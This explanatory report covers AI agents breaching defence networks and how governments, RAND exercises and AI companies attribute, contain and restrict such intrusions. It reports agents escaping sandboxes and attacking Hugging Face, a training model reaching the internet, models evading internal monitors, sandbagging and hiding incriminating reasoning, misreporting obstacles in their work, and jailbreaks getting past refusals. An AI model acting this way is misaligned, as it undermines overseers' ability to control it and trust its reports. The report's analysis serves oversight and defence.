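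Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguishes "deviation" from "bounded" and "strict" loss of control. Roughly, a deviation is a harmful departure from what people intended that falls short of a national emergency. In bounded loss of control, people can regain control only with great difficulty, and in strict loss of control they cannot regain it. The Hugging Face attack looks most like a deviation. The categories depend on how severe an event is and how hard it is to contain, so even an agent with a narrow task could in principle cause the worst kind.

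To judge aims, investigators need evidence that the two kinds of agent would produce at different rates.

| Evidence | Agent chasing a narrow task | Agent seeking lasting power |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | Holds something the task requires | Offers control or resources, whatever the task |
| When the task ends | Loses interest in the access | Keeps the access and tries to extend it |
| If someone offers the data legitimately | Usually takes it and stops | Breaks in anyway |
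| What it collects | Files and logins that help with the task | Computing power, money and accounts with many uses |
| Concealment | Hides from checks that might fail it | Hides from people who might shut it down |

Stolen credentials alone are weak evidence that an AI agent is seeking lasting power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 percent of agents caught in a break-in are seeking it, and that 95 percent of those agents steal credentials, as do 80 percent of the others. Finding stolen credentials then raises the probability that an agent is seeking lasting power from 1 percent to only about 1.2 percent. Evidence that an agent kept extending its access after its task ended is much stronger. If half of the power-seeking agents do this but only 1 percent of the others do, finding it raises the probability from 1 percent to about 34 percent.

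Even that evidence could mislead. A human attacker may have told the agent to keep its access, in which case the lasting aim is the human's. Some narrow tasks also have no natural end. An agent told to keep a table of defence spending up to date might hold on to a ministry's password for years, which would look to the ministry much like a plan.

Researchers can test the explanations by rerunning the same model on a copy of the network, with an unrelated task or with the data it sought already provided, to see whether it still breaks in. A narrow goal becomes a poor explanation if the model breaks in across many tasks. If it stops as soon as it has the data, lasting ambition becomes a poor explanation. However, a model that recognised the test might behave differently.

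A defence ministry that found an intruder could do little of this alone. Its logs would show the commands that reached its machines and perhaps the files that left. Whoever ran the agent would have its instructions and written reasoning. That might be a company in another country, a hostile government or someone unaware that the agent had ever entered the ministry's network.

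## How would a government respond to an AI intruder?

A government that found an AI agent in a defence network would have to start containing it before knowing who had sent it, or whether anyone had. Disconnecting machines and replacing passwords make sense whoever is responsible. Deciding whether to retaliate or use diplomacy is harder, because the right response to a hostile state could be a serious mistake if nobody controls the agent.

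### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND simulated this problem in a tabletop exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs over two months, starting in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, players acted as the US president's most senior security advisers, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

At the start of the game, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. One week later in the game, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. Their motives are unknown, and they do not communicate.

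| Players' background | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Analysts filled 33 of the 50 seats, and only the fourth run included only current and former officials. The exercise is therefore better evidence of how people who study such crises would reason than of what a real cabinet would do.

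#### Incompatible responses

If China had launched the attack, the players considered it an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would also prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

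The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so it would have to guess whether China or a rogue AI was behind the attack. Mobilising against China over a rogue AI's attack would alienate a badly needed partner and might start a war, while cooperating with China after it had attacked could show it how American defences worked.

The players also said that fear of further attacks would push them to respond more aggressively. Uncertainty about the culprit can have the opposite effect. In cyber exercises described in a report that The Republic of Agora (2025) republished, players in scenarios involving China and Russia held back from retaliating quickly because they were unsure who had attacked. One wanted to "stall for time, yet take forceful action". Real leaders would probably feel both pressures at once.

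Regardless of who was responsible, the players favoured strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and of military command and communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" responses, which slightly overstates the case, because isolating a data centre that turns out to be uncompromised could cut off a hospital. The players themselves wanted better estimates of the side effects of emergency measures.

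#### Missing capabilities

Many players thought that the government's existing capabilities would be insufficient. They wanted:

- Fast analysis of AI models: the ability to capture a copy of an agent, study it, trace its owner and tell whether the attack was an accident. Players noted that most of the necessary experts work for private companies.
- Selective shutdown: a way to turn off the most dangerous or exposed machines without turning off everything. Players did not know which machines those were, and many would belong to companies or come from foreign manufacturers.
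- Communications and backups: players in one run pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the telecommunications network that a response would rely on. All four groups wanted backups for services such as finance, food and health care.
- Means of counterattack: suggestions ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.
- Deterrence: options to discourage other states from exploiting the crisis.

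All four groups also wanted a back channel to China about rogue AI. The AI-incident channel announced in September 2026 may partly meet that need. The groups agreed less about the public's role. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

#### What four runs can show

The most pessimistic conclusion, that an effective response to rogue agents might be nearly impossible, follows largely from the scenario. RAND assumed that the agents had already spread through systems worldwide, which no agent is publicly known to have done, and did not estimate how likely this was. It also ran the exercise only four times, with small changes to the scenario between runs. The exercise is most useful for identifying the questions officials would ask and the tools they would lack.

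A hidden breach of one defence network might kill nobody and leave officials weeks to investigate, but it would give them far less evidence than a wave of crashing vehicles would.

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says it has run hundreds of simulations. RAND's Rich Girven names another scenario in the same series, Cyber Surprise. A later set of exercises drew on more people with relevant jobs. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing an AI-enabled crisis. The sessions were part of a programme that included the UK's AISI.

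### How investigators attribute an intrusion

Attribution means establishing who carried out an intrusion and who is responsible for it. If staff at the supply depot in the earlier example noticed the clerk's account trying to open other depots' orders at three in the morning, they would check their own records first, then look for evidence elsewhere.

The depot's logs record when the account was active, what it tried to do and which internet address the commands came from. Several requests per second, as in the GTG-1002 campaign, suggest that software is sending them, but ordinary scripts are fast too. A better sign of an AI agent is that it adapts, for instance by reading an unfamiliar error message and trying a sensible alternative within seconds.

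Investigators then try to identify the model and the account it runs on. The depot's logs will rarely show either, because the exchange between the agent program and its model takes place on other computers. Investigators need one of those computers, or files from it, to see the exchange. In the Thai case, logs on the attackers' server showed which agent program they had used.

If the model is commercial, its developer may hold the best evidence. Investigators can send the developer the times, addresses and file names from the depot's logs, and the developer can search its customers' sessions for them. A match could lead to an account, payment details and the user's instructions. Commercial models are therefore risky for spies. Threatbeat's *When AI Runs the Operations* notes that the Chinese hackers who used Anthropic's coding agent risked exposure.

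Such a match depends on the victim and the developer finding each other. That took nine days in the Hugging Face case, even though OpenAI had the agents' records. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) recommends a widely accessible database that links misuse of AI models to malicious cyber activity. Such a database could shorten the delay, provided that developers noticed the misuse.

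The name on an account may be false, but an intercepted message or an informant could reveal which person or government was using it. Intelligence agencies often cannot publish such evidence without exposing its source, so allies and the public may have to accept the conclusion without seeing the evidence.

Investigators also have to establish who instructed the agent and what they told it to do. Someone may have told the agent in the depot to break in, or only to find figures on engine parts. Text on a website may have misled it. The instruction could also have come from another agent, as it did for some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

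The hardest part of proving that an AI acted on its own initiative is showing that nobody ordered it to break in. A few pages of transcript with no such order are weak evidence, since the order may be in an earlier session or in a file that the agent read. An investigation may also identify the account's owner without establishing whether the owner wanted a break-in.

#### When the agent runs on rented or stolen computers

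If the agent ran on a rented server, investigators can ask the cloud company who the customer is. The answer may be a false name, a stolen payment card or a reseller in another country. When the rental ends, the company may wipe the server and rent it to someone else, which can erase the agent's instructions and written reasoning. Investigators therefore have to get the server preserved quickly, perhaps under foreign law.

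Investigators who trace an intrusion to a hijacked device find another victim, such as the owner of a router that Volt Typhoon took over. If they trace it to a stolen key for an AI service, they find the customer who lost the key. If the attackers use an open-weight model, the developer may have no records of its use. The only full record of the agent's instructions may then be on the hijacked machine, where the attackers can delete it.

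The skill of an attack has also become a poorer clue to who was behind it. In an earlier RAND study, people who had help from AI did not do significantly better at offensive cyber tasks, and they almost never succeeded at the harder ones. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that by April 2026, AI had made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. Investigators therefore have less reason to rule out amateurs after a sophisticated intrusion.

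These difficulties make it easy to confuse an AI agent working for a spy with one that has exceeded its task. In both cases, the trail may end at a computer whose owner knows nothing about the intrusion. Someone may have hijacked the computer, or the owner may have started the agent for an ordinary job and never checked what it did.

### Watch the intruder or remove it?

Defenders who find one compromised account can close it at once, but this may warn the intruder, which can then switch to an account they have not found. If they watch quietly instead, they can learn how much of the network the intruder has reached, but the intruder may steal more data or start deleting it.

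A simple model with invented numbers shows how the two risks pull against each other. The intruder controls four accounts that the defenders have not found. Each day of watching has a 30 percent chance of revealing each account that is still hidden, and each day there is a 3 percent chance that the intruder does serious damage. If all these chances are independent, the probability that after *n* days the defenders have found every account without suffering serious damage is:

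(1 − 0.7ⁿ)⁴ × 0.97ⁿ

| Days of watching | All four accounts found | Serious damage by then | All found and no serious damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| 3 | 19% | 9% | 17% |
| 7 | 71% | 19% | 57% |
| 11 | 92% | 28% | 66% |
| 21 | 99.8% | 47% | 53% |

The chance of a clean removal is highest on day 11. After that, the added risk of damage outweighs what the defenders learn by waiting. If the risk of damage were 20 percent a day, the chance would peak at only about 16 percent, on day 6. The defenders would then probably do better to disconnect the affected systems immediately, even if they never learned exactly where the intruder had been.

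Fast AI agents strengthen the case for acting early. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained broad administrator access in less than 13 hours, so a week of observation would have been too long. A busy agent reveals the accounts it is using sooner, but the people who read the alerts and decide what to do work no faster. It would make more sense to watch an agent that did very little, as Volt Typhoon did.

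Defenders can reduce the risk while they watch. They can move the most sensitive files out of reach, or plant a login that no real user needs, so that any attempt to use it exposes the intruder.

### Removing the intruder

Before acting, the defenders need a communication channel that the intruder cannot read. Otherwise, an agent with access to the staff's email could track the plans for its removal, and it could read thousands of messages much faster than a human spy.

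The defenders then isolate the affected machines. Cutting the network's outside links stops an agent that runs elsewhere, though any code it has left behind may keep running. If the model runs inside the network, the defenders also have to separate the machines from one another. They should copy the machines' memory and logs before switching anything off, because the agent's instructions may exist nowhere else.

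If a known company runs the agent, calling that company may stop it faster than anything the defenders can do themselves. But the passwords it has stolen will still work, so the defenders have to revoke every password, key and open session the intruder may have obtained, all at about the same time. If they replace them one by one, the intruder can use those that still work to create new accounts. Even one forgotten key can let a later agent back in, as happened on OpenAI's software store.

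Responders must rebuild the machines that the intruder controlled, using clean copies. If the intruder was in the network for a long time, recent backups may also contain its code, while older ones lack months of genuine records. Any notes the intruder left for later agents may be ordinary text, which a search for malicious software would miss.

The armed forces have to keep working during the response. Commanders can send orders by radio, by satellite or over another network, and a depot can go back to telephones and paper, but only if people have practised. These methods are slower, and a clean-up can last more than a year, as the one after agent.btz reportedly did. A ministry without a workable fallback may feel forced to leave a compromised network running.

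### Last-resort options against a rogue AI

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three extreme responses to an agent that had already spread far beyond one network. He considered only measures that might work worldwide and that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice. He assumed that the AI posed an imminent, catastrophic threat to people and to the US government.

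#### Electromagnetic pulse

Nuclear explosions in space produce electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer roughly estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 detonations. Nobody knows how much equipment this would disable, because buildings weaken the pulse and many devices have some protection.

The attack would also have to hurt the AI more than the people fighting it, who need electricity and communications too. Other nuclear powers could mistake it for the start of a nuclear war. Vermeer concludes that it may not be a viable option, and his reasons are convincing. Even if the pulse worked, the retaliation could be as disastrous as the original threat.

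#### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would aim to stop copies of the AI from spreading and coordinating. Vermeer considers disrupting the systems that direct internet traffic, disrupting those that translate website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting major hubs and cables.

He finds none of them reliable. The internet has too many alternative routes and too many owners in too many countries. Disrupting website names might be more manageable for the United States, but names are mainly a convenience for people, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and delete every copy, and organise that work without the internet.

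#### AI against AI

Vermeer also discusses two speculative kinds of program. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed, while "hunter/killer AI" would search for the rogue AI and delete it.

Restrictions that keep an AI built to hunt down a rogue AI under human control might make it too weak to win, but without them it could become a second rogue AI. Its important advantage is that its owners could run it on whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have only stolen computers. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other options, but nobody has shown that they would.

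Many people suggest these measures without considering what they would involve. Keating (2026), in *How to kill a rogue AI*, quotes Vermeer's complaint in Vox that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as dividing a network or cutting power to a data centre, but these are the measures that matter when a single defence network is breached. Shutting down the internet would do little about a model running inside an air-gapped system, and the system's owner could switch off the servers with far less disruption.

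### Preparing before a breach

Vermeer concludes that governments should agree on coordinated responses before a crisis, because acting alone at short notice is dangerous and unlikely to be enough. The players in the Robot Insurgency exercise also wanted a detailed plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) advises governments to set up a framework for decisions about AI-enabled attacks even though the timing and precise capabilities are unknown.

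The US Army has begun to involve the companies that have much of the expertise. On 27 April 2026, it held a half-day exercise at the Pentagon with 14 senior cybersecurity executives from companies including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The aim was to speed up the use of AI agents in cyber defence, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026).

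An exercise of this kind can introduce people who may need each other in an emergency, but a response plan must ensure that someone at the AI company can answer an urgent call at night, confirm that it comes from the defence ministry, and stop an agent without destroying its records. The company and the ministry also need to agree beforehand which of those records investigators may see.

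## How do AI companies track and restrict cyber capability?

AI companies test their own models, compare the results with danger levels they define themselves, and add restrictions when a model reaches one. On 1 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI put in its highest category of cyber capability. OpenAI began releasing it two days later, with the most advanced hacking abilities blocked for most customers. The companies wrote most of these rules and can change them, so how well they work depends largely on how carefully the companies apply them and whether outsiders can check.

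### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company has said it will apply stronger safeguards. The company defines the ability and tests whether a model has it. Someone then has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and the company has to put the matching safeguards in place.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model that has reached the High threshold until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

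The High and Critical cyber definitions below both refer to zero-days, which are flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. The High definition comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, and the Critical definition comes from OpenAI's announcement of Astra's rating. Each definition lists two abilities, and a model needs only one of them to meet it.

| Level | First ability | Second ability |
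|---|---|---|
| High | Develop "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems" | Give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites |
| Critical | Find and exploit zero-days "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention" | Devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal |

High and Critical models differ mainly in how much a person has to do. A High model could be a very good assistant to skilled intruders such as GTG-1002's operators, whereas a Critical model could work on its own once given a target. Neither definition contains a number, so OpenAI's own staff judge how many systems count as "many" and when a risk is small enough.

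METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that AI companies' policies share, such as conditions for halting development, but notes that each policy is unique. OpenAI's labels therefore can't serve as grades for the whole industry, and a rival's model may be just as dangerous without being labeled Critical. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished AISI's simulated corporate network months before OpenAI rated any model Critical.

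### OpenAI's path from High to Critical

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cyber capability. OpenAI can treat a model as High without finding that it has reached that level, and it had already said it would plan as though each new model might reach it.

OpenAI was at first unsure how to classify Astra, too. On 7 August, after a few days of tests, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model was Critical. By 1 September, it had enough evidence to say that Astra met the threshold.

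Part of that evidence came from ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can build exploits for known flaws. Astra scored 100 percent. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these while producing far less text. It also found and used two zero-days. OpenAI also cited the experts' tests on a hardened browser and operating system.

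This is strong evidence that Astra can do the kind of work the definition describes, but weaker evidence that it can do so in "many" critical systems, because these examples involve only a few programs. Astra also failed all of Irregular's most difficult challenges. OpenAI may therefore have applied the label a little early. That would be the safer mistake, because a company that rates a model too high loses time and sales, while rating it too low could leave a dangerous model with weak protection.

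#### What was withheld?

OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, with paying ChatGPT users and software developers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Most of these customers could not use it for advanced security work, which OpenAI reserved for a small group of testers and planned to extend to more defenders through Daybreak later.

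For everyone else, OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, runs filters that look for misuse, and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get round the model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the time, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Repeated attempts could still succeed. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would get past the refusals at least once about 59 percent of the time, and the filters would then have to catch the misuse.

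The safeguards may also stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A ChatGPT user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but when another company's software is using the model, the task stops.

OpenAI has since given the Critical rating to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as well, according to the AI blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Critical is the highest level, so the rating no longer distinguishes a model that barely qualifies from one that is far more capable.

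### Who gets the strongest tools first?

Anthropic and OpenAI both give selected defenders more access to their models than the public has, so the defenders can fix flaws before attackers find them. Anthropic did this with Mythos through Project Glasswing, under which US intelligence agencies tested their classified systems.

Daybreak takes applications and has two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends Daybreak Blue to most defenders, for work such as finding flaws, reviewing code and responding to intrusions. When the tiers began in August, Blue members could use GPT-5.6 Sol without its outer layer of cyber filters. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks on systems, and offers models that OpenAI has trained for security work and to refuse less often. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders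 had found AI models unwilling to help with their jobs.

In November, OpenAI began giving Daybreak Red customers a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites two accounts of what the model found. According to CyberScoop, it discovered at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser and developed exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. TechCrunch instead described the Linux work as patches for 948 "potential issues", some of which might be harmless, and put the cost at $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per issue.

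CyberScoop also reported that the software's owners had patched all the flaws. If so, anyone who installs the updates benefits, including armed forces that run Linux, even if they have never applied to Daybreak.

Software that only the military uses is a harder case, because outsiders are unlikely to check it. Its owner or maker would have to run the model, and would need the AI company's approval to do so. A small contractor, or the defence ministry of a country with little influence in Washington, might have to wait while better-connected organisations fixed their systems. Access can also end, as it reportedly did for the NSA during the US government's dispute with Anthropic. OpenAI offers defenders $1 billion in credits on its *Daybreak* page, which would help those who cannot afford the models, but OpenAI would still decide who could join.

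Some security researchers object that even members get too little access. They told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI's reason for being selective is that a thief who took over a Daybreak Red account would have some of the best hacking tools available. For GPT-6 Cyber, the company added identity checks, account security requirements and more monitoring.

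OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that the world is in a "defender's window", a short period in which AI can give defenders an advantage. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, which suggests roughly how long a restricted release might keep a new ability away from most attackers. The delay helps only if defenders install fixes in time, and on an old military system that could easily take longer than seven months.

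### Which pauses have ended?

OpenAI stopped or slowed its work several times after the Hugging Face attack. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, training in which a model gradually learns to behave in ways that earn high scores for its results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the first pauses, and later accounts cover the rest.

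| What stopped | Reason | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research runs in which its strongest models could execute code or use the internet | Hugging Face attack | Restarted in stages under new controls; a significant number of Astra runs were still waiting on 18 August |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Hugging Face attack | Yes, after two weeks |
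| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Need for more evidence about safety | Yes, on 28 August |
| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet on 20 September | Yes, on 1 October, after 11 days |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | More time to meet its safety criteria | Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November |
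| Anthropic: some tests that gave models internet access | Stricter rules for evaluations | Described as temporary; end date unclear |
| Anthropic: pre-training of new advanced models | Strengthening safety; Anthropic says no incident prompted it | Planned to last six weeks; restart unconfirmed |

The clearest cases of a company giving something up are the September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other companies were applying comparable standards. But the pause was short, and OpenAI released a stronger model less than two months after it ended. According to thezvi, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model behaves as intended, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

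The September incident also raises doubts about how much the summer's pauses had fixed. In August, OpenAI described new controls meant to keep models off the internet even if one part of the system failed. About a month later, a research model got out through a misconfigured network service. Either the controls did not yet cover that run or they did not work as intended. OpenAI has since said it should train its most advanced models without a direct connection to the live internet, and that it cannot guarantee a stronger model won't break through.

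### Does the new monitoring work?

Before July, OpenAI did not monitor every research run in which a model used tools. Under its August rules, detectors check the model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces. If they find something suspicious, AI investigators review the model's actions and written reasoning, and serious cases go to human staff. OpenAI expects staff to pause the run unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

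OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack to see whether its new system would have caught it. In the replay, the system sent an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had already studied that attack in detail when it improved the system. Alerts are also of little use if nobody acts on them. In June, an alert led OpenAI's staff to the right test, but they let it continue.

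September's incident was a better test because nobody had planned it. The system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at it three minutes later. But Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reported that the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for two and a half hours after the alert. Under OpenAI's own rules, staff should have paused it about two hours earlier. OpenAI has since described a central stop system called Control Room, which addresses the failure to stop the model. By the company's own figure, it can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

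A longer-term problem is that newer models are harder to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could do badly on purpose without being detected when testers told it to, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors when they asked it to carry out sabotage. These tests show what Astra can do when instructed, and OpenAI found it less likely than Sol to break safety rules. But thezvi notes that GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, so OpenAI can rely less on a model's reasoning to find out what it is doing.

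#### What do companies tell the public?

OpenAI disclosed the September escape within a week, but took much longer to tell Australia about the Medicare portal. It can still largely choose what it publishes about events inside its own systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who sued the company in November, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is an allegation, and the incidents may vary greatly in seriousness, but if the number is roughly right, the well-known cases are a small part of the total.

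### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has come closer to keeping the promise. Six people from METR now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may question these publicly.

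OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Their tasks are much more limited, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or details of model design |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; restrictions on publishing what employees say |
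| METR at OpenAI | Unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no publishing of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem free to talk to staff. Even Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with an employee the company hasn't pre-approved. The article also quotes Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact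 for the Hugging Face investigators before the company fired him, calling the original pledge an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The critics are right that this access falls short of an employee's, but it is still more than the six days that Wijk and colleagues had. Apollo Research can also tell the public when OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said. The choice of questions may matter more than the access. None of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out, or whether its cyber ratings are correct.

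The companies also choose their evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess, which removes one conflict of interest. But an evaluator that wants to be invited back still has a reason to soften its criticism. Another of Anthropic's evaluators, Faculty, belongs to Accenture, whose contractor allegedly connected a Claude agent to NIPRNet. Accenture denies this, but its ownership of Faculty illustrates how few organisations have the necessary expertise and no other ties to the industry.

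### Can companies grade themselves?

OpenAI designs many of the tests, runs them, and interprets the results. A company in that position may be tempted to rate a dangerous model too low. The Critical rating is more credible because it went against OpenAI's interest in releasing Astra quickly, but it also advertised the model's power to security customers.

Outside tests give some support to the rating, because Astra later solved AISI's hardest cyber range, but they give less support to OpenAI's claims about Astra's behaviour. OpenAI repeated the hardest tasks from the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, with tempting targets planted nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the targets in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that the absence of failures in these tests did not show that Astra would be reliable elsewhere. Astra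 soon proved unreliable in AISI's supply-chain simulation.

A company can also rewrite its rules. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had a reasonable argument for doing so, since events that summer had shown that it needed better rules for models still in training. The changes so far have mostly made its practice stricter. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any advanced reinforcement-learning run continues. But it calls a full "safety case", the kind of detailed argument used in aviation and nuclear power, an "aspirational north star", which leaves plenty of room to go ahead with something less.

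#### Models that never leave the company

Restrictions on customers do not cover a model that its developer is still using internally. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model. OpenAI's Critical threshold is meant to cover internal use, but the safeguards start only after someone suspects that a model has reached it. OpenAI extended monitoring to all tool use by Astra on 7 August, when it first thought the model might be Critical, but Astra already had whatever abilities the tests had just found.

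OpenAI now encrypts saved copies of Astra-class models, tests their behaviour before staff can use them, and limits their use at first. These sensible precautions will probably matter more as the gap between private and public models grows. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some unreleased models are more capable and harder to control than any on the market, and that some may never be released, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not remove the risk. It may even reduce outside scrutiny, because outsiders can't run pre-release tests on a model with no release date.

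Around the start of December, OpenAI's leaders proposed common limits that would require every company to prove its safeguards before a model passed a set level of capability. This could reduce the fear that a company that pauses will fall behind. But the main measure they suggested is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text and is at best an indirect measure of hacking ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that companies' figures are hard to compare. OpenAI published its own figures, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from its internal code.

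## What do national governments require?

Most of what governments ask of AI companies about hacking is still voluntary. The binding rules were mainly written for other purposes, such as controlling exports or protecting defence contracts, and are poorly suited to an AI agent that breaks into a network without being told to. The US government has shown that it can force a model off the market within a day, but its agreement with the leading companies on controlling their agents is not legally binding.

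### Who can test a model?

The UK's AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model or to stop a company from releasing one. Companies give it access by agreement, sometimes before release, and OpenAI let it test Astra with the cyber filters switched off. This arrangement has worked well so far, but it depends on the goodwill of companies when AISI publishes results that embarrass them.

The US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and also works by agreement. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it assess early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) explains that in June the president ordered a voluntary system of government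 reviews before release. Officials finished the framework for these reviews by the 1 August deadline. On the day they were due to brief companies, the White House would not say whether it would publish the framework, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. A company left out of the briefing would have had to decide whether to join without having seen the terms.

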